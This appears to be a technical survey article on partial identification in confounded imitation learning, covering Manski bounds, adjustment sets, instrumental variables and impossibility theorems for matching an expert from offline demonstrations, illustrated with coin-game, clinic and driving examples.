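# Partial identification and worst-case policies in confounded imitation learning

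## Confounded demonstrations and what it means to be unidentifiable

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the imitator, learns how to act from recordings of another agent, the expert, that already acts well. The expert might be a driver or a physician. Engineers use this method when they cannot write down a reward, the number that scores how well an action turned out. For example, they can easily film good drivers but have no satisfactory formula for good driving.

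The imitator learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation it can observe. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, the imitator learns to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation and then acts on its own predictions. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward under which the expert's conduct would be optimal, and then trains a policy to collect that reward. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the performance guarantees for both methods depend on the imitator observing everything the expert acted on.

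*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers drones that film highway traffic from above. The footage shows the speed and position of a car and of the car in front. The driver also watched the tail lights ahead, which the drone cannot see, and those lights affected both what the driver did and whether it was a good thing to do. An unobserved confounder is a variable like this, which is missing from the record but affects both the recorded action and the reward or next state. In a small version of the example where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1, but an imitator that exactly matches the driver's action frequencies at every recorded speed and position earns 0.5 on average. More footage would not help, because the frequencies are already exactly right.

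Different environments can produce the same footage but require different driving. Stating precisely when this happens requires notation that distinguishes watching an action from taking it.

### Seeing an action and setting it

The standard model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state S, takes an action X, receives a reward Y and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor. An MDP with one step and no state is called a bandit.

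*Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models the confounder as a hidden variable U, drawn at every step. The expert's action is a function of the state and U. The reward and the next state are functions of the state, the action and U. The imitator's policy can use only the state.

An analyst can use such a record to work out how often a good reward followed when the expert chose action x. This is P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that one sees x. The imitator instead needs P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y when it sets the action to x regardless of what the expert would have done at that moment. The do-operator replaces the mechanism that chose X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism in the environment unchanged.

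A clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how far apart the two numbers can be. The record omits the patients' age U, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The physician gives treatment 1 to patients with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. Patients recover on treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − Δ for some Δ > 0, so treatment 0 is better. With Δ = 0.1, 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 recover in the record, and nobody on treatment 0 does, because they are all old. If the whole population received the same treatment, the order would reverse, with 40% recovering on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1.

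In problems with many steps, the same gap can also appear in the transitions between states. In a second example from the same work, a shop manager's unrecorded errors affect the order placed, the day's profit and the next day's stock. When the shop is empty and the manager orders nothing, the recorded profit averages 0.1, but it averages 0.82 when a policy sets the same action in the same state. The probability of full shelves the next morning is also 0.1 in the record and 0.82 under the policy. Ruan and colleagues call the transition probabilities and average rewards in the expert's record nominal. The standard imitation methods apply when these match the values under do(x), which they call causal consistency. An unobserved confounder can break the match in the rewards, the transitions or both.

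### Demonstrations and logged data

Demonstrations contain the expert's states and actions but no rewards. Logged data contain states, actions and rewards (or outcomes, such as recovery) from some past policy, which may or may not be expert.

Nobody can work out a policy's value without observing rewards, even when there is no confounder. Zhang and colleagues state this as a general result, and Bareinboim and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose that a car's distance from the one ahead always equals the driver's action X, and that the reward is α times that distance, with α unknown. A policy that chooses X = 1 with probability p, and X = 0 otherwise, has value αp. The demonstrations are the same for every α, positive or negative, so we cannot tell from them whether p should be high or low.

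Imitation learning avoids this problem by assuming that the expert does well enough and seeking only a policy that earns at least as much as the expert did. When the expert and the imitator observe the same things, cloning achieves this without knowledge of the reward, because the same actions in the same situations lead to the same results. Under confounding, that argument no longer holds, and the missing rewards matter a great deal. Most worst-case methods start from the average recorded reward of each action, so they need logged data. Ruan and colleagues work from demonstrations instead, but they assume that the imitator has a family of candidate reward functions that includes the expert's nominal reward.

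### One record, two environments

A bandit with one hidden coin is enough to show the problem. Let U be a fair coin flip and X the action, each either 0 or 1. The reward is X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they are equal. The expert sees U and picks the rewarded action with probability q. The imitator never sees U.

With q = 1, this is the bandit that opens the paper by Ruan and colleagues, and the expert earns 1 in every round. Because the hidden coin is fair, the expert's recorded actions look like coin flips, so an imitator that copies them also chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average. When q = 0.8, the expert errs in a fifth of the rounds and earns 0.8 on average. The imitator still earns 0.5, and no other policy would do better. A policy that picks action 1 with probability p earns p on average when U = 0 and 1 − p when U = 1. The two cases are equally likely, so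 the overall average is 0.5 for every p.

Suppose next that the record is logged data that includes rewards as well as actions, which is more than an imitator usually gets. These data still don't identify the environment, because a second environment with no confounder produces the same record. In that second environment, the "expert" chooses by flipping a coin, and either action is rewarded with probability 0.8.

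| | Confounded model (q = 0.8) | Model with no confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the recorded action | The expert sees U and picks the rewarded action with probability 0.8 | A coin flip |
| Source of the reward | X xor U | 1 with probability 0.8, for either action |
| Share of rounds with X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share of rounds with X = 0, Y = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of rounds with X = 1, Y = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
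| Share of rounds with X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expert's average reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average reward when the imitator sets the action | 0.5 | 0.8 |

However long the record runs, the analyst can learn only the four rows of shares from it, and these are the same in both environments. Yet the imitator falls 0.3 short of the expert in the first environment, while in the second any policy matches the expert.

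There are other candidates besides these two models. An unrecorded, possibly weighted coin could decide before each round which of the two applies. The record would stay the same, but the average reward from setting an action could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the weighting.

In both models in the table, the two actions are equally good for the imitator, but this is not true of every environment with the same record. In one such environment, action 1 would certainly have been rewarded whenever the expert chose 0, and action 0 would never have been rewarded when the expert chose 1, so "always 1" is the better policy. The record is consistent with this environment because it never contains the reward of the action not taken. If the roles of the two actions are swapped, "always 0" is the better policy.

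A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data and the assumptions together fix it uniquely, given unlimited data. The expert's own average reward is identifiable from the logged data above, but the reward from setting X = 1 is only partially identified, which means that the data and assumptions confine it to a set of values, usually an interval. Any correct interval here has to contain both 0.5 and 0.8. A bound is sharp if tightening it would require further data or assumptions. The bounds 0 and 1 are correct but not sharp, because action 1 earned a reward in some recorded rounds, and an imitator that always chose it would have earned a reward in those rounds too.

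Under these definitions, whether a value is identifiable depends on the assumptions as much as on the data. An analyst who assumes there is no unobserved confounder can calculate a value of 0.8 directly from the recorded data, but this is an overestimate of 0.3 if the first model is correct.

Whether an imitator can match the expert is a separate question from whether a policy's value is identifiable, as two examples from Zhang and colleagues show. In the first, the expert's action X copies a hidden fair coin U, a recorded variable W copies X, and the reward is 1 when W equals U. The expert always earns 1. In environments with this structure, where the action affects the reward only through W, logged data generally identify a policy's value. Here that value is 0.5 for every policy that cannot observe U, so an imitator without access to U cannot match the expert even if it knows exactly how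 the environment works. The second example has no confounder, and the reward is unrecorded. Copying the expert's action frequencies reproduces the expert's performance exactly, although that performance cannot be computed from the data.

### Cases where the record is enough

Some confounded records still determine a good policy. To check whether they do, Zhang and colleagues start from a causal diagram, a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. They look for an adjustment set, a set Z of recorded variables, available to the imitator, that blocks every connection between action and reward other than the action's own effect. If one exists, the imitator matches the expert by copying the expert's action frequencies given Z. They also prove that if none exists, the diagram alone cannot establish that imitation will work, though particular features of the data sometimes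 still can. Ordinary cloning is the special case in which Z contains everything the expert used. In the driving example, the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward, and no recorded variable blocks that connection. If the light did not affect the reward, speed and position would be a sufficient Z.

In a long task, the adjustment set for each step can grow with the length of the history before it. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, limit it to a sliding window of the last few steps. They prove that the shortened sets remain valid if influences, including hidden ones, extend over only a bounded number of steps and the causal structure repeats over time. Their main test is a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with a hidden wind. The recorded variables include a compass that the wind disturbs, which the adjustment procedure excludes.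 Imitators that kept the compass did about as well during training, but after the wind changed they never solved the medium or large maze. The best adjusted method solved the medium maze in 90.7% of runs and the large one in 58.9%, compared with 87.6% and 55.9% for the expert.

These scores are high, but the method needs a known causal diagram, and the proof does not fully cover the test. The expert in the maze also senses its own orientation, which the imitator cannot, and Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that the exact condition for imitation fails there. The high scores therefore show empirically how much information the remaining variables carry. On the medium maze, one of two harder tasks with a simulated humanoid, the best adjusted method reached 24.7% and the expert 33.8%. The compass harms the imitator only when the wind changes between training and use, whereas in the coin example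 the imitator loses even though nothing changes.

A second way to avoid unidentifiability applies to noise that the expert did not see. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, divide the hidden variables into those the expert observed and those nobody observed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same division, under the names privileged information and confounding noise. Airline pricing involves both. The staff who set the profit margin know about seasons and events that the dataset omits, but they do not know the operating costs at the time, and these costs then shift the recorded price. The recorded action is the expert's intended action plus noise. Because the noise persists over time and also affects the states, a plain regression of actions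 on states gives the wrong policy.

The remedy is an instrument, a recorded variable that meets three conditions. It has to be associated with the input of the regression (here the recent history), to have no direct path to the recorded action, and to be independent of the noise. Shao and colleagues use the part of the history that is more than k steps old, where k is the number of steps after which the noise has died out. Averaged over all the cases that share the same old history, the noise comes to zero. What survives is an equation with one unknown, the expert's average intended action given the full history:

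E[ recorded action − policy(history up to now) | history up to k steps ago ] = 0

To solve this, their algorithm first learns to generate plausible recent histories from old ones, then fits the policy on the generated histories instead of the contaminated ones.

How good the resulting policy is depends on the other kind of hidden variable. For a task of T steps, Shao and colleagues prove that the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

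T² (c ε ν + 2δ)

where ε is the error left after training, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c reflects how the noise is distributed, and δ measures how badly the history reveals what the expert privately saw. More data can shrink ε but not δ. In the coin example U is a fresh flip every round, so the history says nothing about it. The method would identify the best history-based policy perfectly well, and that policy earns 0.5. Shao and colleagues are explicit that they identify this policy and not the expert's private variables, and that they avoid the impossibility result of Ruan and colleagues only through stronger assumptions. The noise must add to the action, which they consider implausible in much of healthcare, and someone has to supply k or an upper limit on it, which data generally cannot verify.

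In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to find the instrument from the data. Each candidate is an earlier state. They fit a function of the current state to the current action so that the residual has mean zero given the candidate, then test whether the residual is fully independent of the candidate. Under their conditions, only valid instruments pass. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, however, every candidate passes, valid or not, so the data cannot determine which instrument to use. This happens because the fit forces the correlation between the residual and the candidate to zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent.

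Neither route works when the expert acted on a hidden variable that also affects the reward or the next state, and neither an adjustment set nor the history compensates for it. The coin U is such a variable, and a physician's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient looks may well be another. Without further information, such as a proxy (a recorded variable that carries information about U), the data are consistent with a range of values for a policy, and the imitator has to choose without knowing where in that range the true value lies.

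## Bounds that assume nothing about the confounder

When the expert chose action x, the logged reward is what a policy that always chooses x would have earned in that round. The reward for x in the other rounds is unknown, but if it has a known minimum and maximum, the policy's average reward must lie within a limited range. The economist Manski (1989) used this fact in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* to bound the effect of an action without assuming anything about why people chose it. The working paper became a journal article in 1990, and the bounds are now named after him.

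### Filling in the missing rewards

Let Y_x be the reward that action x would earn in a given round, whether or not the expert chose x. The average of Y_x over all rounds is the value of always choosing x, and it splits into two parts:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[Y | X = x] · P(X = x) + E[Y_x | X ≠ x] · P(X ≠ x)

The record supplies everything on the right except E[Y_x | X ≠ x], the average reward that x would have earned in the rounds where the expert did something else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, however, this average does too. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the bounds:

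E[Y | X = x] · P(X = x) ≤ E[Y | do(X = x)] ≤ E[Y | X = x] · P(X = x) + P(X ≠ x)

The width of the interval is P(X ≠ x), the probability that the expert chose an action other than x. The bounds are sharp because the record does not restrict the missing rewards, so for any number in the interval, some environment produces the same record and gives x that value.

To estimate the lower bound, an analyst enters a reward of 0 for every round in which the expert did not choose x and averages over all rounds. Entering 1 instead gives the upper bound. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, gives the general version for rewards between K₀ and K₁, where the width is (K₁ − K₀) · P(X ≠ x). If the reward has no limits, the average of the missing outcomes could be any number, so the data place no bounds on the mean even when very few outcomes are missing. The median still has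 finite bounds as long as the record contains more than half of the outcomes.

In the coin example with q = 0.8, the expert chose action 1 in half of the rounds and earned a reward in 80% of those, which contributes 0.4 to the value of always choosing 1. The other half can contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so this value lies in [0.4, 0.9]. By symmetry, so does the value of always choosing 0. The interval contains both 0.5 and 0.8, as any correct interval must.

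In the clinic example, the bounds are much wider for treatment 0 than for treatment 1. The physician gave treatment 1 to 80% of the patients, and 37.5% of those recovered, so the recovery rate under treatment 1 is between 0.3 and 0.5. Only 20% received treatment 0, and none of them recovered, so its recovery rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The true rates are 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 0. The rate for treatment 1 equals its lower bound because every patient who did not receive it was too old for it to work. The worst case can therefore be the actual one, even in an example that was not designed to produce it.

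### Bounds for rewards and transitions

Ruan and colleagues apply the same argument separately in each state of a Markov decision process, and their impossibility proof builds on the result. Let P(x | s) be the nominal propensity, the probability that the expert takes action x given the observed state s alone. R̃(s, x) is the average reward in the record after x in s, and T̃(s, x, s′) is the recorded probability of moving on to state s′. The corresponding values when the imitator sets the action, R and T, satisfy

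P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) ≤ R(s, x) ≤ P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) + 1 − P(x | s)

P(x | s) · T̃(s, x, s′) ≤ T(s, x, s′) ≤ P(x | s) · T̃(s, x, s′) + 1 − P(x | s)

The two lines have the same form because the probability of moving to s′ is the average of a variable that equals 1 when the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise. The transition bounds don't involve rewards, so an imitator can compute them from demonstrations alone. The probabilities of all possible next states must also add up to 1, so when P(x | s) is below 1, only one next state at a time can reach its upper bound.

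Both intervals have width 1 − P(x | s), so they shrink to a single point wherever the expert always takes the same action. Suppose a driver brakes every time the gap ahead falls below five metres. Ice on the road might affect what happens next, but it had no influence on the choice to brake, so the recorded consequences of braking in that state are unconfounded. For an action that the expert never took in a state, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

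When the data are confounded, variation in the expert's logged actions widens the interval around the expert's usual action, since any of that variation might reflect something the expert saw. Analysts like such variation when there is no confounding, because it lets them compare one action with another.

The bounds also limit how misleading a record can be. In the empty shop, ordering nothing led to full shelves with probability 0.1 in the record but 0.82 under a policy. The upper bound is at least 0.82 only if the nominal propensity of ordering nothing is at most 0.2. A gap this large is therefore possible only because the manager rarely ordered nothing when the shop was empty.

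### What happens over many steps

One way to apply Manski's theorem to a longer task is to treat the entire sequence of actions as a single action. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) uses this approach to check a digital twin, a computer simulation of a particular real-world process, against recorded data. A recorded trajectory then counts as evidence about a plan only if the expert followed the plan at every step. If the expert agrees with the plan half the time at each step, independently, only 1 in 1,024 trajectories match it after ten steps. The other 99.9% could have ended in any way under the plan. These bounds also ignore all observations except the initial one.

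It is usually better to bound each step separately and then combine the results. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) does this for treatment plans that respond to a patient's changing condition. For each state and action, it works out the set of transition probabilities that are compatible with the data and the causal assumptions. It then works backwards from the last step, so that the worst value of each later state is already available when the calculation reaches an earlier one. With the bounds of Ruan and colleagues, the worst value of taking x in s is

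P(x | s) · [ R̃(s, x) + discount factor · average worst value of the recorded next states ]
+ (1 − P(x | s)) · [ 0 + discount factor · worst value of any possible next state ]

In other words, a share P(x | s) of cases follows the recorded data, and the rest receive zero reward and move to the worst available state.

Playing the coin game for ten rounds without discounting shows how much this can help. An imitator that always chooses action 1 has a true expected total of 5, and the different calculations give these intervals:

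| How the analyst uses the record | Interval for the total reward |
|---|---|
| Only trajectories that match in all ten rounds | 0.008 to 9.998 |
| For each round, trajectories that match up to and including that round | 0.8 to 9.8 |
| Each round separately | 4 to 9 |

The coin game is a favourable case, because it has no states and a bad round does no lasting damage. Suppose instead that the task has a crash state, in which all reward stops permanently. The record contains no crashes, but it doesn't rule out that action 1 would have caused one whenever the expert chose 0. Half of the remaining probability can then go to the crash state at every step, so the lower bound for the ten rounds falls from 4 to 0.8, which is no better than the middle row of the table. To avoid this, an analyst needs outside knowledge of which states can follow which. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*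 includes this knowledge as a list of possible next states for each state and action.

Bounding steps separately also requires assuming that the confounder's value is drawn afresh at each step. Ruan and colleagues assume this in their model, and *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* excludes hidden variables that persist across several periods. A hospital example shows what goes wrong when the confounder does persist. Half of all patients are robust. The physician can see which ones, but the record omits this. The physician sends only the robust patients to a ward, always gives them the same drug there, and they all recover. Frail patients would not recover on this drug.

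Since the physician never varies the treatment on the ward, the one-step interval for the drug shrinks to a single value, a recovery rate of 1. An imitator might therefore send everyone to the ward and expect everyone to recover. Only half would, because the recorded ward patients are not the ones the new policy would send there. The whole-trajectory interval is still correct. Half of the recorded patients followed the plan and recovered, so the recovery rate is between 0.5 and 1. Many hidden variables in medicine, such as frailty or a chronic illness, also persist from one step to the next. For them, the narrower one-step intervals can be wrong, and the valid whole-trajectory intervals may be too wide to be of much use.

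### Whether such wide bounds can guide action

Complaints that worst-case bounds are too wide are older than Manski's bounds. In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when some people don't answer a survey. Cochran later decided that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful, as Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*.

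Manski showed that the no-assumption bounds on the difference in value between two actions always include zero, so an imitator can never use them to establish that one action is better than the other, however lopsided the record. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1 without data, and the data halve the width of that range. In the clinic, treatment 1 could be up to 0.5 better or worse than treatment 0.

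The intervals also get wider on average as the number of actions grows. With k actions in a state, the interval widths add up to k − 1, so the average width for ten actions is 0.9. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, any exact value typically has probability zero, so its interval covers the whole range of the reward.

Manski replies that the width measures what the data leave undetermined, and that researchers who find a wide interval should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that inferences become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. An analyst can always reduce the interval to a point by assuming there is no confounder, but logged data alone cannot refute this assumption, because the missing rewards might have had the same average as the recorded ones.

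This is a good argument for reporting the interval, but an imitator still has to act. Manski discusses the maximin rule, which chooses the action with the highest lower bound. An action's lower bound is the average reward over all rounds, counting the reward as zero whenever the expert took a different action, so the rule favours actions that the expert took often and with good results. In the coin example, the two actions tie at 0.4. In the clinic, maximin selects treatment 1, which guarantees a recovery rate of 0.3, although treatment 0 would have achieved 0.4. The guarantee is valid, but the choice stays close to what the physician already did.

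The bounds can still change a decision. In an example with a biomarker, *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* shows that maximin can select a different treatment plan than a calculation that uses the recorded transition probabilities without correcting for confounding. The new plan is better in the worst environment that the data allow, but not necessarily in the true one.

Modest assumptions can narrow the bounds considerably. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records separately put a treatment's survival rate in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If their patients would respond equally well on average, the true rate must lie in all three intervals, which narrows it to [0.5, 0.6]. An imitator with recordings of several experts could use the same method, provided that the experts faced comparable situations. If the intervals had no value in common, the assumption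 of comparability would be false, but a common value does not prove it true. With recordings of only one expert, an analyst can instead assume a limit on how strongly the confounder influenced the expert's choices.

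## Why offline demonstrations alone cannot guarantee expert performance

In the coin example, the worst-case bounds guarantee an imitator 0.4 per round, while the expert earned 0.8. More generally, Ruan and colleagues prove that when a confounder may affect both rewards and transitions, no policy learned from the record is certain to do as well as the expert, however long the record is. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that even when the imitator can see everything the expert saw, a record that omits this information can fit the best possible policy and the worst possible one equally well.

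### An environment that defeats every imitator

The theorem of Ruan and colleagues concerns the confounded Markov decision process described earlier, in which U is drawn anew at every step and the imitator sees only the current state. It assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and positivity, which means that every combination of state, action and reward has positive probability in the record. The expert therefore takes every action in every state at least occasionally, and every action sometimes yields a positive reward.

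For any such record, there is a single environment that would produce the same data but where every policy available to the imitator earns less than the expert from every state. This is stronger than finding a separate bad environment for each policy, because it means that even knowing the environment would not let the imitator match the expert.

The proof for a one-step task takes only a few lines. In state s, the expert's average reward is the sum of P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) over all actions x, and each term is the reward that the expert earned through one action. Suppose that an action would have earned nothing in the rounds where the expert chose a different one. The record allows this, and the value of setting x then equals its lower bound, P(x | s) · R̃(s, x). An imitator that picks x with probability π(x | s) earns the left-hand side below, and the expert earns the right-hand side:

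Σ π(x | s) · P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) < Σ P(x | s) · R̃(s, x)

Both sides have the same terms, except that the imitator's are multiplied by probabilities that add up to 1. With two or more actions, at least one of these probabilities is below 1, and positivity makes every term on the right greater than zero, so the inequality is strict. The expert gets the sum of the terms, while the imitator gets a weighted average of them, which is at most the largest term.

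In the environment for the coin record with q = 0.8, only action 0 would be rewarded in 40% of rounds, only action 1 in another 40%, and neither in the remaining 20%. The expert sees which case applies, takes the rewarded action if there is one, and otherwise flips a coin. This reproduces all four shares in the record. The expert earns 0.8 and every imitator earns 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 available in the original coin game.

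In longer tasks, the environment has bad transitions too. If the imitator takes an action that the expert would not have taken at that moment, it earns nothing and moves to the state from which the expert would earn least. When the two are in the same state and choose the same action, the consequences are the same. When their actions differ, the expert earns something on average and moves to a state at least as good as the worst one, so the imitator falls behind and cannot catch up. Ruan and colleagues prove this by induction, starting from the last step, where the one-step proof applies, and working backwards. The same environment also works for endless tasks with a discount factor below 1, because the record determines the expert's value in every state and therefore which state is worst.

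Ruan and colleagues also tested the imitator on 1,000 random MDPs, each with two states, two actions and two possible rewards. It fell short of the expert in all of them, rarely by as little as 0.5. For one instance, they give the full distribution of the recorded data and report a gap of 1.9019 between the expert and their proposed method, which did better than the standard methods.

Many environments share that record, so the size of the gap depends on which one the imitator faced. Under the published probabilities, the expert earns 0.432 per step in one state (0.241 from action 0 and 0.191 from action 1) and 0.381 in the other (0.208 and 0.173). In the worst-case environment, an imitator does best by always choosing action 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 2.16 and the expert's is 4.06, a gap of 1.90. The published figure therefore appears to come from the worst environment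 that fits the record. If the other 999 instances were similar, the test confirms that the construction works but does not show how imitators fare in typical confounded environments.

### A record that fits two opposite policies

Tennenholtz and colleagues consider a much better equipped imitator. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context, such as a patient's impairment or a user's tastes, that stays fixed for the whole episode. Both the expert and the imitator see the context when they act, but the recorded demonstrations omit it, perhaps for privacy reasons or because engineers added the feature to the system later. The imitator can also practise in the real environment, where it learns the transitions and how common each context is, but it never sees a reward. The mix of contexts may have changed since the demonstrations were recorded, which is called covariate shift.

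The smallest example has three states, A, B and C. Every episode starts in A, and the agent chooses whether to go to B or C and then stays there. Only B gives a reward in context 1, and only C does in context 2. The expert always goes to the state that gives the reward, so if 70% of the recorded episodes had context 1, 70% of them go to B and 30% to C.

A different policy could swap the expert's actions, going to C in context 1 and B in context 2. If only 30% of the recorded episodes had context 1, this policy would also go to B 70% of the time. Both explanations give the same occupancy measure, which is how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state or state-action pair.

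| | Expert's true policy | Swapped policy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in context 1 | B | C |
| Choice in context 2 | C | B |
| Mix of contexts 1 and 2 that explains the record | 70/30 | 30/70 |
| Discounted share of time in A, B and C (discount factor 0.9) | 0.10, 0.63, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.63, 0.27 |
| Reward that would make the policy optimal | B pays in context 1, C in context 2 | C pays in context 1, B in context 2 |
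| Episodes that reach the paying state, given the true reward | 100% | 0% |

The imitator doesn't know the old mix of contexts or the reward, so it has no reason to prefer the first column. If it chooses the swapped policy, it earns zero. More practice won't reveal the mistake, because the imitator doesn't see rewards during practice either.

The general theorem requires at least as many contexts as actions, and transitions that do not depend on the context. To see why it holds, suppose each action has its own context. A "matched" policy takes action i in context i, and a "rotated" policy takes action i + 1 there, with the last context going back to the first action. If action i makes up a share d(i) of the record, the matched policy could have produced that record if context i occurred with frequency d(i), and the rotated policy could have produced it if context i occurred with frequency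 d(i + 1). When the reward is 1 for action i in context i and 0 otherwise, the matched policy always receives 1 and the rotated policy always receives 0. Rewarding action i + 1 in context i instead reverses the result. Each policy is therefore optimal under one reward and has the lowest possible value under the other, which Tennenholtz and colleagues call catastrophic.

The written proof covers a single state. With more states, the starting state must also be independent of the context, but the theorem's statement mentions only the transitions. The three-state example meets this extra condition. If patients with different impairments began in different rooms, someone reading the record could infer the context from the room.

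Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the effect of shift in RecSim, a simulator in which users choose from lists of recommended documents. Each list had ten documents, and 20 features described each user. The imitator learned from 100 trajectories of an optimal expert, with the user features removed. Among the recorded users, the average feature value rose from 0.27 for the first feature to 0.71 for the last. The researchers then changed the population that the imitator served, using a shift strength between 0 and 1. At 0 the population matched the record, at 0.5 every feature averaged 0.59, and at 1 the order of the features was reversed.

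With no shift, the imitator achieved the optimal score. Its performance fell as the shift grew, and at strength 1 its policy was catastrophic, even though it still looked optimal by the imitator's own measure. Tennenholtz and colleagues chose these populations to produce severe shifts, and they caution that the populations may not be realistic. Still, the experiment shows that catastrophic imitation can occur in a problem with many more than three states.

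### Missing information and missing knowledge

An imitator can do worse than the expert because it lacks what the expert saw, or because it does not know how the environment works. The total shortfall splits accordingly:

expert's value − imitator's value = (expert's value − best value without U) + (best value without U − imitator's value)

The first bracket is the information shortfall, which would remain even if the imitator knew the environment perfectly. The second is the identification shortfall, the performance lost by not knowing which of the compatible environments is the real one. The table shows both shortfalls for four environments that produce the same coin record. The expert earns 0.8 in each. The imitator is a behavioural clone, which chooses each action half the time.

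| Environment | Best value without U | Information shortfall | Clone's identification shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coin game (X xor U) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No confounder | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the expert's choice ever pays | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Action 1 always pays when the expert chose 0, and action 0 never pays when the expert chose 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.25 |

Full knowledge of the environment does not help the imitator in the original coin game, but it does in the last row. There, an imitator that knew the environment would always choose action 1 and beat the expert by 0.1, whereas the clone earns 0.65.

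The theorem of Ruan and colleagues involves both problems. In the environment they construct, the third row of the table, every policy performs worse than the expert, so the imitator could match the expert only by observing U or something that reveals it. There is also an identification problem, because the imitator cannot determine from the record whether it is in that environment or in a harmless one like the second row.

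The theorem of Tennenholtz and colleagues isolates the identification shortfall. Their imitator sees the context, so its information shortfall is zero, and with full knowledge it would act exactly as the expert does. The swapped policy's entire loss comes from the imitator not knowing the reward and the old mix of contexts. The remedy also differs from that for an information shortfall. If the imitator could go to B once in context 1 and see the reward, it would know which of the example's two policies was right.

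Demonstrations alone can also be insufficient when the goal is to copy the expert's actions rather than to earn reward. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) describes a driver who responds to both the car's speed and the road's grip, but the record omits the grip. No policy based on speed alone can reproduce this driver on every road. The best substitute is to take the action the driver would choose most often at a given speed, across all roads.

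Suppose that 70% of roads are dry, and that the driver brakes hard on dry roads and gently on icy ones. A policy that always brakes hard disagrees with the driver on 30% of roads, and no policy based on speed alone can do better. But if the driver goes slowly mainly on ice, most of the recorded braking at low speed is gentle, so the clone learns to brake gently at low speed. If something then sets the car to that speed regardless of the road, the clone disagrees with the driver 70% of the time. Of these 70 percentage points, 30 arise because the clone does not observe the road surface, and the other 40 arise because the low-speed recordings come mostly from icy roads, which are not representative of roads in general. Bo and Ghassami show that demonstrations alone do not always identify the better policy.

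### How much depends on each premise

Positivity determines how much the imitator can lose in Ruan and colleagues' worst case. In that case, an imitator that always takes action x in a one-step task falls short of the expert by exactly the reward the expert earned through other actions. The clinic example violates positivity because all the physician's successes came from treatment 1. An imitator that always gives treatment 1 is therefore sure to match the physician's 30% recovery rate, even though the data are confounded and the physician used both treatments.

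When positivity does hold, the theorem proves that the worst-case gap is above zero, but the gap may still be too small to matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expert takes the same usual action at least 99% of the time in every state. In a one-step task, an imitator that always takes the usual action loses at most 0.01. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 10, so the discounted number of times the expert departs from its usual action is at most 0.1. The imitator loses at most the maximum total reward of 10 for each departure, so its expected loss is at most 1.

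The worst case also requires an extremely strong confounder, one that led the expert to choose an action whenever it would have earned a reward. Few hidden variables have that much influence. For example, a driver who brakes when the car ahead shows no brake lights loses some time, but probably not the entire reward. An analyst who can justify a limit on the confounder's influence can rule out the worst-case environment and guarantee the imitator a higher reward, but the limit has to come from outside the demonstrations.

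Restricting the imitator to the current state, by contrast, does not worsen its performance in this theorem, because U is drawn anew at every step. The theorem does not cover persistent confounders such as road grip or frailty, for which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* uses the history.

Tennenholtz and colleagues' result depends on the rewards being unknown, but Ruan and colleagues' result holds even when rewards are recorded, because their environment reproduces them along with the states and actions. Therefore, neither demonstrations nor logged data with rewards can guarantee expert performance under full confounding.

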